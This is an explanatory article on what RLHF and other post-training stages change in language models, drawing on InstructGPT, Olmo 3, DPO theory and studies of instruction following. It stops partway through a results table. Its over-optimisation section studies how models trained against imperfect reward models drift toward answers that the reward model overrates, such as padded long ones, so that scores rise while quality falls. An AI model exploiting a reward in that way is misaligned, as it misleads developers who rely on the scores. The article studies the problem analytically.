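# What RLHF changes in a language model: preferences, knowledge and reasoning

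## The training stages, and what "aligned" and "capable" mean

A language model is a program that takes some text and computes how likely each possible next token is (a token is a word or a piece of one). Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Developers first train the model on a very large body of writing, then train it further to behave like an assistant. The best-known part of that further training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely. RLHF became widely known with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

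Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares two models' responses to the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model with no assistant training, continues with "George W. Bush" and then keeps generating text about the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law, a convention on plant varieties and some calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant that the Allen Institute for AI built on the same base model, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops.

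Both responses contain the right name, so the later training did not supply it. That training made the response stay on the question and then end. We cannot tell from one sample whether the base model could also have produced the dates of the two terms.

### From raw text to an assistant

Most developers keep their training methods private, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and saved models from every training stage of its Olmo 3 family (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The models have 7 billion or 32 billion parameters, which are the adjustable numbers that training sets.

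Pretraining comes first and uses nearly all the training text. Olmo 3 was pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of text, much of it from web crawls, with academic PDFs added. The objective throughout is to raise the probability of the token that actually came next, and nobody labels any passage as a good answer. The result is a base model, which continues a text in whatever way the preceding text makes likely. In Lambert's illustration, a base model given "What is the capital of France?" might continue with "What is the capital of Germany?", because a page that opens with one quiz question often goes on to another.

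Mid-training keeps that objective and changes the data. Olmo 3's developers used 100 billion tokens chosen for code, mathematics and general question answering, and included instruction data and written-out reasoning. They then trained on a further 50 or 100 billion tokens of long documents. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and uses it for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the purpose of mid-training as strengthening particular abilities, such as mathematics and coding, without losing the general ones.

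The model that comes out of mid-training is still called a "base model", which causes confusion because a recent base model may have trained on many assistant-style answers before anyone starts turning it into an assistant. Researchers also classify mid-training differently. Ettinger and colleagues count it as part of building the base model, while Lambert at one point lists it among the techniques of post-training, the usual name for everything that turns a base model into an assistant.

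Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first step of post-training. The data are prompts with example answers, formatted with a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. The model is again trained to predict the next token, but developers usually score only its predictions of the answer's tokens. After SFT, the model responds to a question by answering it. Lambert puts the SFT set of InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, at about 10,000 examples, primarily written by people. Tülu 3 used about a million, drawn mostly from other models such as GPT-4o. SFT on such data can therefore pass on some of a stronger model's skill as well as its manner of answering, which matters later for working out which training stage produced a gain.

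Preference training works on whole answers. Each prompt in the data comes with two or more answers and a mark showing which is better. In the original method, developers train a separate reward model to predict those marks as a score. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the SFT model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant directly on the pairs. Both methods change how likely the model is to give each of its possible answers. SFT trains the model only on answers to imitate, while preference training also includes answers to avoid.

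Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the judgement of quality with an automatic check. The data are problems with known final answers or programming tasks with tests, and they need not include worked solutions. The model attempts each one, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. Models trained this way for a long time typically write lengthy reasoning before they answer.

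*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons at length, was trained on roughly 200,000 preference pairs for DPO and 105,000 prompts for reinforcement learning. These datasets are tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in base training. The gap in training time is smaller. Ettinger and colleagues report that all the base training of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 47 days and post-training took about 9.

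Developers often depart from this conventional order, and when they do, "after RLHF" is not a well-defined point in training. DeepSeek-R1, the 2025 model that made RLVR famous, went through SFT, then large-scale RLVR, then SFT again on filtered outputs, then a round of reinforcement learning that used both automatic checks and reward models. In several 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, developers train a set of specialist models (nine for Kimi K3, more than ten for DeepSeek V4) and then use them as teachers for one final model.

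### Three things called RLHF

Strictly, RLHF means reinforcement learning against a reward model trained on human preferences. Many writers also use the term for all preference training, including DPO. The loosest use, common since ChatGPT, covers all of post-training. Lambert acknowledges these different uses and treats RLHF in the strict sense as one part of preference training, which is itself one part of post-training.

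Lambert's own opening example shows how easily the strict and broad meanings of "RLHF" get mixed. He introduces the Tülu 3 answer as the work of a model trained with RLHF "and other post-training tools". But his lecture slides, *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026), list Tülu 3 among the models he built with DPO, and its reinforcement learning stage used verifiable rewards. So this standard illustration of what RLHF does comes from a model that wasn't trained with RLHF in the strict sense. The word "human" is also used loosely, since much of the feedback today comes from AI systems, according to the slides.

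Whether a claim about RLHF is true can depend on whether the term means post-training as a whole or the strict method. "RLHF teaches a model to answer questions" is fair in the broad sense but mostly false of the strict method, since SFT has normally done that already. "RLHF improves mathematics" may be a claim about RLVR, which uses no preference data. To judge such claims, a reader needs to know which data went into the training.

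### Capability and default behaviour

A model's capability is what it can do with the best possible prompting, sampling or light tuning. Its default behaviour is what it does when simply asked. Elicitation means getting a model to show a capability it already has. In the literature on post-training, "aligned" mostly describes default behaviour, meaning that the model answers the way raters or its developer want. A model that is aligned in this sense may not behave as they want in situations that no rater looked at.

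A base model can be capable of answering a question without being aligned to answer it. If the prompt only asks for the capital of France, the model continues with text about Germany and Italy. If three solved questions come first (Spain, Madrid; Japan, Tokyo; Egypt, Cairo), the same model with the same parameters is most likely to continue with "Paris", because the text now follows a question-and-answer pattern.

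Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, measured the effect on six base models. They gave each model 500 mathematics questions and used GPT-4o-mini to classify the responses as answers or continuations of the text. Given only the question, DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, while the Qwen2.5 models answered every time. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often when a template framed the text as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

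They then scored two Qwen models on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, and changed only the text around the question:

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, % correct | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Four worked examples | 50.4 | 61.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1's conversation template | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen's own mathematics template | 33.0 | 50.6 |
| The bare question | 61.8 | 69.0 |

The same 7-billion-parameter model can be useless or rather good depending on a few lines of text around the question. It does better with the bare question than with worked examples, the reverse of the France case. Liu and colleagues hypothesize that Qwen's developers had already pretrained on questions joined to their answers, which would make these "base" models partly assistants from the start. Qwen's developers do report using a chat model's question-and-answer data in pretraining.

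Any measured capability is a lower bound, since someone may find a better prompt. A test can underestimate a model even when the prompt includes worked examples. *Models Know Models Best* (2026) compared multiple-choice tests that score the letter of an option with tests that score the wording of the answer, and found that most tasks suit one format better. Worked examples helped most in the less suitable format, but even with ten of them, models often scored lower than they did in the better format.

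### Pass@k and win rate

Pass@1 is the chance that a single sampled answer is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is. If a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten, its pass@1 on that problem is 10% and its pass@8 is about 57%, because eight independent attempts all fail only 43% of the time. Pass@1 is close to what a user experiences. Pass@k with a large k roughly measures whether the model can solve a problem at all. Liu and colleagues therefore used pass@8 to judge whether base models were ready for reinforcement learning, which has nothing to reinforce if no sampled attempt is ever right. Pass@k is misleading when answers are easy to guess, since eight random guesses at a yes-or-no question will include the right answer more than 99% of the time.

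Win rate is the share of comparisons in which raters, human or automatic, prefer a model's answer to a rival's. It depends on the rival and the raters, and it includes no check that the answer is true. A model's win rate and accuracy can differ widely. In a comparison by Ettinger and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 32B scores 81.9 on AlpacaEval 2, a win-rate test with an automatic judge, but 15.7 on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition. A model of the same size trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs scores 26.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and 70.3 on AIME 2024.

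### Why a score goes up

When a test score rises after training, the model may have gained an ability. The training may instead have elicited an ability that a better prompt would also have revealed, or the model may only have learned to put its answer where the scoring program reads it.

Whether a model follows a test's answer format can greatly affect its score. In *Procedural-Skill SFT Across Capacity Tiers*, Strozzi (2026) tested Qwen3.5-4B on 200 reasoning tasks. A program scored most of them by looking for a final line in a prescribed form, and before fine-tuning the model got 0 out of 200. When a language model judged the responses instead and accepted answers in ordinary prose, the score was 85%. Fine-tuning raised this more tolerant score to 92%, a real gain but much smaller than strict scoring would have shown. Strict scoring could also reverse a ranking. With a written procedure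 in the prompt, a fine-tuned 2-billion-parameter model beat Claude Haiku 4.5, a far stronger system, by 82.5% to 80.0%, but under the tolerant judge it lost by 91.5% to 98.5%. These results come from a single run on a test the author made himself. The model that wrote the tasks also judged the answers, although a second judge from another company largely agreed.

*Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023) reported that training on one example per task raised the share of correctly formatted outputs from 27% to 97%, and the share that exactly matched the right answer from about 13% to 43%. With 200 examples per task, exact matches rose only to 52%.

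Poor elicitation of the starting model inflates gains in much the same way. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning and argued that most had understated how well their models performed before training. In several cases, the trained model scored lower than the starting model did when measured properly. One paper reported 49% for a Qwen mathematics model that scored about 64% in other evaluations. Both figures could be honest, since Liu and colleagues' table shows that changing the prompt alone moves that model's score from 50.6% to 69.0%. A commenter on the post objected that a better testing set-up might raise the scores after training just as much. Chandak and colleagues conceded that they could not check this because, to their knowledge, nobody had released the trained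 models. The commenter's view that the papers give too little evidence for their conclusions seems about right.

Format does not explain all the gains from post-training. *How2Everything* (2026), which trains models to write step-by-step instructions, applied one post-training recipe to Olmo 3 checkpoints from different points in pretraining. The gains required a mature checkpoint, whereas a recipe that taught only a format should have helped early and late checkpoints about equally. The paper concludes that neither format nor memorised web pages can account for the gains. The skill may have been latent in the mature model, or it may be one that only a mature model can learn, and the result is consistent with both.

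### The question in three parts

"What does RLHF change?" is at least two questions. The first is which of the answers a model can already produce becomes its default. Win rates and pass@1 provide evidence about this. The second is whether the trained model can do something that no prompt and no reasonable amount of sampling would have got from the base model. Pass@k provides imperfect evidence about this. Lambert's slides call the choice between eliciting existing abilities and teaching new ones the core question about scaling up reinforcement learning.

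Identifying which stage is responsible for a change requires models saved between the stages. Olmo 3 provides them, along with RL-Zero, a variant that applies RLVR to the base model without SFT or DPO. Even with these models, the stage responsible can be hard to identify. The SFT stage of Olmo 3 Instruct, the version for quick, direct answers, starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so an ability that appears in Instruct may have come from training on long reasoning that the finished assistant never displays.

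## How preference training shifts the probabilities of answers

RLHF in the strict sense uses two main formulas, one to train the reward model and one to train the language model. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) give both for InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and most later methods start from them.

### From comparisons to a reward

OpenAI's labelers saw between four and nine answers to one prompt and ranked them. Four answers yield six pairs, and nine yield 36. If r(x, y) is the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x, its training minimises

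loss = −average of log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) )

Here y⁺ is the answer the labeler preferred, y⁻ is the other one, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The average runs over all pairs, with each prompt's pairs averaged first. A reward gap of 0 predicts that labelers will split evenly. A gap of 1 predicts that 73% will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. This is the Bradley–Terry model of choice. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the model by assuming that a rater perceives each answer's reward plus a random error and picks whichever looks larger.

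Only differences in reward matter, since adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Ouyang and colleagues therefore shifted the scores so that the labelers' own example answers averaged 0. In a cross-validation test, their reward models predicted the choices of labelers whose data they had trained on 72% of the time and those of other labelers 70% of the time. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. So the reward models predicted a labeler's choices roughly as well as another labeler would, which is useful but doesn't amount to measuring the quality of an answer.

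### The penalised objective

The second formula is what the language model's training maximises:

average of { r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) } + γ · average of log π(pretraining text)

π(y|x) is the probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π₀(y|x) is the same probability under the reference model, here the SFT model. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In the first average, the answers come from the model in training, and so the log ratio averages out to the KL divergence from the reference model. β is therefore a price in reward for each nat of drift. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty to stop the model from exploiting the reward model's errors. The last term keeps ordinary text likely, and they added it to repair losses on public tests. Many later recipes omit it, and so does the derivation below.

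### The optimum

The penalised objective has an exact solution, which both Lambert and Zeng and colleagues derive. Fix one prompt. The aim is to choose π so as to maximise the average of r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over answers drawn from π. Dividing by −β turns this into minimising the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/β. Because r/β is the logarithm of exp(r/β), the two terms merge into one:

log{ π(y) / ( π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) ) }

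The denominator is not yet a probability distribution, since its values over all answers do not add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide by it:

π̂(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The quantity to minimise is now the KL divergence of π from π̂, minus log Z. Since Z does not depend on π, we only need to minimise the KL divergence, which is zero when π equals π̂ and positive otherwise. So the best π is π̂. Each answer's new probability is its old probability times exp(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1.

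Take a prompt with four possible answers and β = 0.5:

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(reward/β) | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| B | 0.25 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.85 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.05 | 2 | 54.60 | 2.73 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.5 | 2.72 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

The products add up to Z = 5.45. The default answer changes from A to C, and the average reward rises from 0.40 to 1.37, with a KL divergence of about 1.04 nats. An answer gains probability only if its factor exceeds Z, which here requires a reward above 0.85. D's reward is above the old average but below this threshold, so D loses half its probability.

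Suppose a fifth answer also has reward 2 but starts with a probability of one in a million. It gets the same factor as C, and after division by Z its probability rises about tenfold, to one in 100,000. C is still 50,000 times more likely, because multiplying both probabilities by the same amount leaves their ratio unchanged. The rare answer would need a reward of about 7.8 to reach a probability of one half.

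A single long text nearly always has a tiny probability, so the example is more realistic if "answer" means a kind of answer, such as all the correct ones. The arithmetic is the same, since the probabilities of texts with equal rewards can be added.

### DPO

Nobody can compute Z in this solution, because it is a sum over every possible text. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT, avoids computing Z by making many small updates on sampled answers, and DPO removes Z with algebra.

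Solving the formula for the reward gives r(y) = β · log(π̂(y)/π₀(y)) + β · log Z. For two answers to the same prompt, the term with Z is the same, and it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. In the example, the gap between C and A is 0.5 · log(0.50/0.05) − 0.5 · log(0.11/0.60), which comes to 2, exactly the difference in their rewards. Only differences enter the reward model's loss, so we can put the language model's own probabilities in place of the rewards:

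DPO loss = −average of log σ( β · log(π(y⁺|x)/π₀(y⁺|x)) − β · log(π(y⁻|x)/π₀(y⁻|x)) )

Training starts with π equal to π₀, so the loss starts at its value for an even split between the two answers. Each update then raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and updates are larger for pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

DPO's equivalence with RLHF is weaker in practice than in theory. The derivation lets π be any distribution, but a real network can't set each answer's probability separately. The loss also depends only on the margin between the two answers. Suppose the probability of the preferred answer, C, falls from 0.05 to 0.04, and that of the rejected answer, A, falls from 0.60 to 0.10. The margin has grown, so the loss has improved, but about half of the total probability has moved to answers outside the pair. Lambert calls this preference displacement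 and reports that both answers often lose probability in DPO. He adds that its practical effect is not well understood, though it may be one reason methods that sample new answers during training tend to do slightly better.

### Best-of-n sampling

A reward model can improve answers without training the language model. In best-of-n sampling, software draws n answers from the reference model and returns the one the reward model scores highest. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives log n − (n−1)/n as an upper bound on the resulting KL divergence. The bound is 0.96 nats for n = 6 and 1.09 for n = 7, so by this measure the training in the example moved the model about as far as picking the best of six or seven samples.

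This is only an upper bound, and the actual shift is smaller here because the samples in this small example often coincide. Best-of-6 gives C a probability of 0.26 and B 0.62, a shift of 0.86 nats. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proposes an estimator meant to be closer to the true value than a simple upper bound.

Best-of-n multiplies an answer's probability by at most n, because the reward model can only choose an answer that appears among the samples. An answer with a probability of one in a million needs almost 700,000 samples for an even chance of appearing at least once.

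No method can achieve a higher average reward than π̂ for the same divergence. In practice, reinforcement learning falls well short of this. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that PPO used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for a comparable improvement. Best-of-n stays close to the starting model, but PPO's changes build up from step to step, and without a penalty its divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A model can also drift in ways that don't affect the reward. A trained model's probabilities may therefore be some distance from the target given by the formula.

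### Can preference training only reweight?

The formula partly supports the common view that preference training only changes how often a model gives answers it already had. The new probability is a multiple of the old one, so an answer with probability zero stays at zero whatever its reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) use the same fact in a proof in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, where any finite limit on KL divergence rules out answers that the reference model never gives. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 paper by Korbak, Perez and Buckley that describes RLHF as Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior and the reward as evidence. In Bayesian inference, evidence cannot raise the probability of a hypothesis that the prior puts at zero.

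A language model gives every token some probability at every step, so it gives every text some probability too. This is true even of a network with random parameters, before any pretraining. In this sense pretraining also "only reweights" texts, yet nobody would say that it adds no ability. The claim that preference training only reweights answers is therefore meaningful only with numbers for how likely an answer was at the start and how far training moved the model.

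A given KL divergence limits how far training can raise the probability of a rare answer, but the limit is looser than the worked example suggests. Raising a kind of answer from one in a million to one half requires a divergence of at least 6.2 nats, whatever the training method. The divergence in the example was 1.04 nats, which could have raised the rare answer to almost 10% if training had promoted only that answer. The rare answer ended at one in 100,000 because its reward was no higher than C's, and C was much easier to promote.

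Repeating the training loosens the constraint further. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can keep collecting comparisons of the current best model's answers, training a new reward model on them and then training the language model again. If the rare answer has a reward of 3 instead of 2, and each round uses the previous round's model as its reference, the answer's probability is still below one in 10,000 after one round, but reaches about 6% after four, 31% after five and 76% after six. In theory, six such rounds are equivalent to a single round with β one-sixth as large, so this too is reweighting. In practice, though, raters in the second round compare answers that the first model almost never gave, and they can reward things that nobody could have marked at the start.

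The formula also treats every prompt separately, but an update made for one prompt changes parameters that the model uses for all of them. More than 96% of InstructGPT's training data was in English, and instructions about code were rare, yet the model answered questions about code and sometimes followed instructions in other languages. The formula could not have predicted this change, because no reward for those prompts had entered the calculation. I would not count the change as new ability, because Ouyang and colleagues say that GPT-3 could already do these tasks with more careful prompting. InstructGPT's SFT stage may also be responsible for part of the transfer.

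The most serious objection is that DPO can directly change the probabilities of answers that the model would hardly ever have written, and those answers may contain facts or methods that it lacked. Reinforcement learning works only on sampled answers, so one that the model gives once in a million attempts will probably never come up. DPO's pairs can come from anywhere. Lambert reports that for both Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the preferred answers came from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from Qwen 3 0.6B. Whether DPO gains more from such pairs than SFT does from the preferred answers alone is a separate question. Developers also disagree about how much the origin of the answers matters. Tülu 3's developers found that some of the pairs should include the model's own output, while the Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 recipes rest on the theory that the contrast between the two answers matters more than which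 models wrote them.

So in the idealised case of one round, one prompt, answers sampled from the model itself and a modest KL divergence, training mostly changes the frequencies of answers that were already fairly common. Outside those conditions, the formula isn't enough to establish this, and we need measurements such as pass@k before and after reinforcement learning.

### Over-optimisation

The reward in these formulas is an estimate, and the exponential multiplies its errors along with everything else. Suppose that answer D is long and padded and deserves its 0.5, but the reward model gives it 2.5 because longer answers were usually better in the comparisons it trained on. Lowering β makes training press harder on the score:

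| β | KL divergence, nats | Reward model's average score | True average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 1.56 | 0.71 |
| 0.5 | 1.44 | 2.22 | 0.74 |
| 0.25 | 2.07 | 2.46 | 0.60 |
| 0.1 | 2.28 | 2.50 | 0.51 |

At first quality improves, because even D is better than A, the old default. Then D starts to replace B and C, and quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. This is over-optimisation, and a developer who watches only that score will not notice it.

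Gao and colleagues made the classic measurement in 2022. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of comparisons they needed, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for the humans and called its score the gold reward. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels, and optimised language models against the smaller ones. The gold reward rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the results:

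best-of-n: gold reward = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d · (a − b · log d)

The number a sets the early gain, and b sets the strength of the later decline. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the curve's form using data up to n = 1,000, then found that it correctly predicted the result at n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. This makes the curve more convincing than one fitted only to existing results.

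Larger reward models had a smaller b and so withstood more optimisation. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty was a weaker safeguard than its purpose in InstructGPT suggests. At any given divergence, the gold reward was the same with or without the penalty. The penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

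Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. Length, for example, may be a good sign of quality among ordinary answers but not among very long ones. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both vary equally, then half of any increase in the score comes from noise. Under their assumptions about the noise, quality would improve more slowly than the score but would never decline. Their experiment leaves out another source of error, the things human raters wrongly reward, because it treats the gold model as correct by definition.

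New comparisons on the current model's answers should help with that kind of failure. Gao and colleagues calculate from their fitted curve that covering the same distance d in k rounds, each with a new reward model, adds b · d · log k to the final gold reward. They assume, but had not tested, that a and b stay constant from round to round. The extra rounds do not reduce the share lost to ordinary noise.

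DPO has the same problem even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in which Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall for methods of this type.

In September 2026, Aouad and colleagues repeated the 2022 design with current models to study how much the amount of preference data matters. A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold reward. They tested reward models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each one, they looked for the highest gold reward it could reach, using best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples or a direct calculation of π̂ on the same samples. The peak grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, which increases by a factor of only 1.4 between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

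The square root fitted closely, but for the smallest reward model a plain logarithm fitted almost equally well, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. For the two larger reward models with noise-free labels, the square root predicted significantly better than the logarithm.

Their theory gives the same shape. If σ now stands for the spread in quality among answers, K for the permitted KL divergence, M for the number of comparisons and p for the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain in quality is at most

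σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The smaller of the divergence and the data term limits how much quality can improve. Letting the model drift further than the data term supports doesn't improve quality and risks over-optimisation. A developer should therefore allow more drift as comparisons accumulate, but only in proportion to the logarithm of their number.

The theory assumes from the outset that preference training only selects among existing answers, so it supports that view less strongly than it appears to. It starts from a fixed stock of answers and a starting model that cannot distinguish good ones from bad, and analyzes how well comparisons can guide the choice among them. The experiments also involved choosing among answers that an unchanged model had already written. Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences and with actual training of the language model to later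 work.

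## How instruction following appears

GPT-3 is the base model from which OpenAI built InstructGPT. When given a request in French for a short story about a frog who travels through time to ancient Greece, it produced three more story requests in French, including one about a child whose imaginary friend makes time travel possible. Ouyang and colleagues print this response next to InstructGPT's, which begins to tell the frog's story. GPT-3's continuation kept the language, the genre and even the time travel, so it had not misunderstood the request. But such requests, like the quiz question about the capital of France, often appear in lists on the web, so the most likely continuation is another item.

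Base models don't always fail this way. When a prompt asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 produced four multiple-choice options without picking one, but it did answer the question in about half of all samples. Ouyang and colleagues did not select among the outputs, but they chose these prompts to illustrate the difference, so the examples show what the failure looks like but are weak evidence of how common it was.

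### From GPT-3 to InstructGPT

The 2022 InstructGPT experiment compared several ways of getting answers out of the same base model. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors as labelers through Upwork and Scale AI, after a screening test on handling sensitive material. Most of the prompts came from customers trying out earlier versions of InstructGPT on OpenAI's website. Customers seldom sent plain instructions to GPT-3 itself, so the labelers wrote the first batch of prompts themselves. SFT used about 13,000 prompts with example answers, reward model training used 33,000 with ranked answers, and reinforcement learning used another 31,000 that needed no human labels. The test prompts came from customers whose data was not used in training.

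Plain GPT-3 got the lowest ratings, and adding a fixed prefix of worked examples to each request improved them. Two of the researchers had each spent an hour looking for good prefixes, and the team kept the one whose outputs the reward model scored highest. SFT improved the ratings further, and reinforcement learning against the reward model improved them again.

In direct comparisons at 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time and to GPT-3 with the prefix 71 ± 4% of the time. Writing the prefix took a couple of hours and roughly doubled GPT-3's share of wins, from 15% to 29%. InstructGPT also beat the SFT model 73% of the time, slightly more often than it beat GPT-3 with the prefix, even though the SFT model was the better of those two. The percentages rank the models, but adding or subtracting them doesn't show how much each step contributed.

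To check whether the models had learned only the tastes of the 40 original labelers, Ouyang and colleagues hired a separate group who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test. This group ranked the models in much the same way. The researchers also tried prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, in case the usual test prompts favoured models trained to follow instructions, but the results did not change significantly. Neither check removes the influence of the researchers, who wrote the labelers' guidelines, or of OpenAI's choice of customers.

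In the best-known result, labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. This shows that on ordinary customer requests, a small model that attempts an answer is more useful than a model a hundred times larger that often doesn't. The result doesn't show that the small model has more knowledge or reasons better, because if GPT-3 responds to a request for a story with three more requests, it loses the comparison however good a story it could have written. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether answers are true, the small InstructGPT did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

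The small model kept its advantage when GPT-3 had the prefix, and that result is harder to dismiss. But a single prefix for every kind of request is a weak way to elicit what GPT-3 can do, and a fair test of ability would give both models the same training.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples each from FLAN and T0, two collections of public language tasks rewritten as instructions. These models did about as well as GPT-3 with the prefix and worse than the SFT model, which had learned from far fewer examples. Labelers preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 ± 4% of the time and to the T0 model 79 ± 4%.

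The likely reason is a mismatch of tasks. Public collections are weighted towards tasks that a program can score, such as classification and question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers wanted, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%. A model can learn to follow one kind of instruction and remain mediocre at the kind people send. The ranking might well have been different if the test had consisted of classification tasks.

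### Training on answers alone

SFT normally trains a model on instructions paired with answers, which suggests that the model learns to match one to the other. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues tested this in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024). They replaced the instruction in each of 1,030 varied examples with an empty string, then trained two 7-billion-parameter base models, Llama 2 and an early OLMo, on the answers alone. A model trained this way learns what answers look like in general, but it can't learn from the data which answer suits which request.

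At test time, the models received instructions as usual and followed them. The answers-only Llama won 43.3% of automatic comparisons against the same base model trained on full instruction-answer pairs. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The untrained base model won 2.4%. The figures for OLMo were 43.7% and 4.7%. Hewitt and colleagues considered whether the answers revealed the instructions by restating them, but fewer than 10% began with a restatement, and removing most of these barely changed the OLMo result.

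Training that makes answers more likely, regardless of the request, can lead a model to answer correctly if the base model already ranks the right answer above other answers and only ranks non-answers higher. Suppose that after a request for a tiramisu recipe, a base model continues with further requests 95% of the time, other irrelevant text 4% of the time, a tiramisu recipe 0.9% of the time and an answer to a different request 0.1% of the time. If training makes every text that looks like an answer 1,000 times likelier relative to everything else, the probabilities after rescaling are 82% for the tiramisu recipe, 9% for wrong answers and about 9% for further requests.

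Hewitt and colleagues tested whether real base models rank answers as this explanation requires. For each instruction, they compared the probability of its own answer with that of an answer to another instruction chosen at random. The base Llama model gave the right answer the higher probability in 80.4% of cases, and the instruction-tuned version did so in 77.4%. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Guessing would give 50%. These figures are probably too low, because a text's probability falls with its length, so a short wrong answer can get a higher probability than a long right one.

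An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, independently ran the same kind of experiment on newer base models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Mistral families, using three different sets of answers. Human raters found 94% of the base 9-billion-parameter Gemma model's responses unacceptable, but accepted about 90% after the model was trained on answers alone.

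Human judges compared an answers-only Llama model with one trained on full instruction-answer pairs and called 72% to 82% of the comparisons ties, depending on the training set. The model trained on pairs won 13% to 21%, and the answers-only model won 4% to 7%. An automatic judge that had to name a winner picked the answers-only model 39% to 41% of the time, close to what Hewitt and colleagues found. An and colleagues read the comparisons that the answers-only model lost and found that the other model had often used a format better suited to the request, which seems to be most of what a model learns from the pairing.

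One objection is that the base models may have trained on instructions with answers during pretraining. Hewitt and colleagues could not rule this out for Llama 2, so they repeated their experiments on OLMo, whose developers had not deliberately included such data. Even so, the web contains many questions followed by answers. An and colleagues suggest that a base model could learn how the two go together from Stack Exchange threads, among other sources. The result is less surprising for recent base models, which are often trained on instruction data during mid-training.

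### Why narrow training has broad effects

Hewitt and colleagues found that SFT doesn't even need to teach a model what a good answer looks like. They trained the two base models on a single narrow task and tested them on general requests. They also wrote three rules by hand and applied them to Llama 2 without any training. The table shows how often each version beat the same base model trained on the 1,030 full pairs.

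| Training or rules | Llama 2, % wins | OLMo, % wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| Varied answers without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| Mathematics word problems with solutions | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Titles with poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Requests for short Python programs, with code | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Names of dishes with recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
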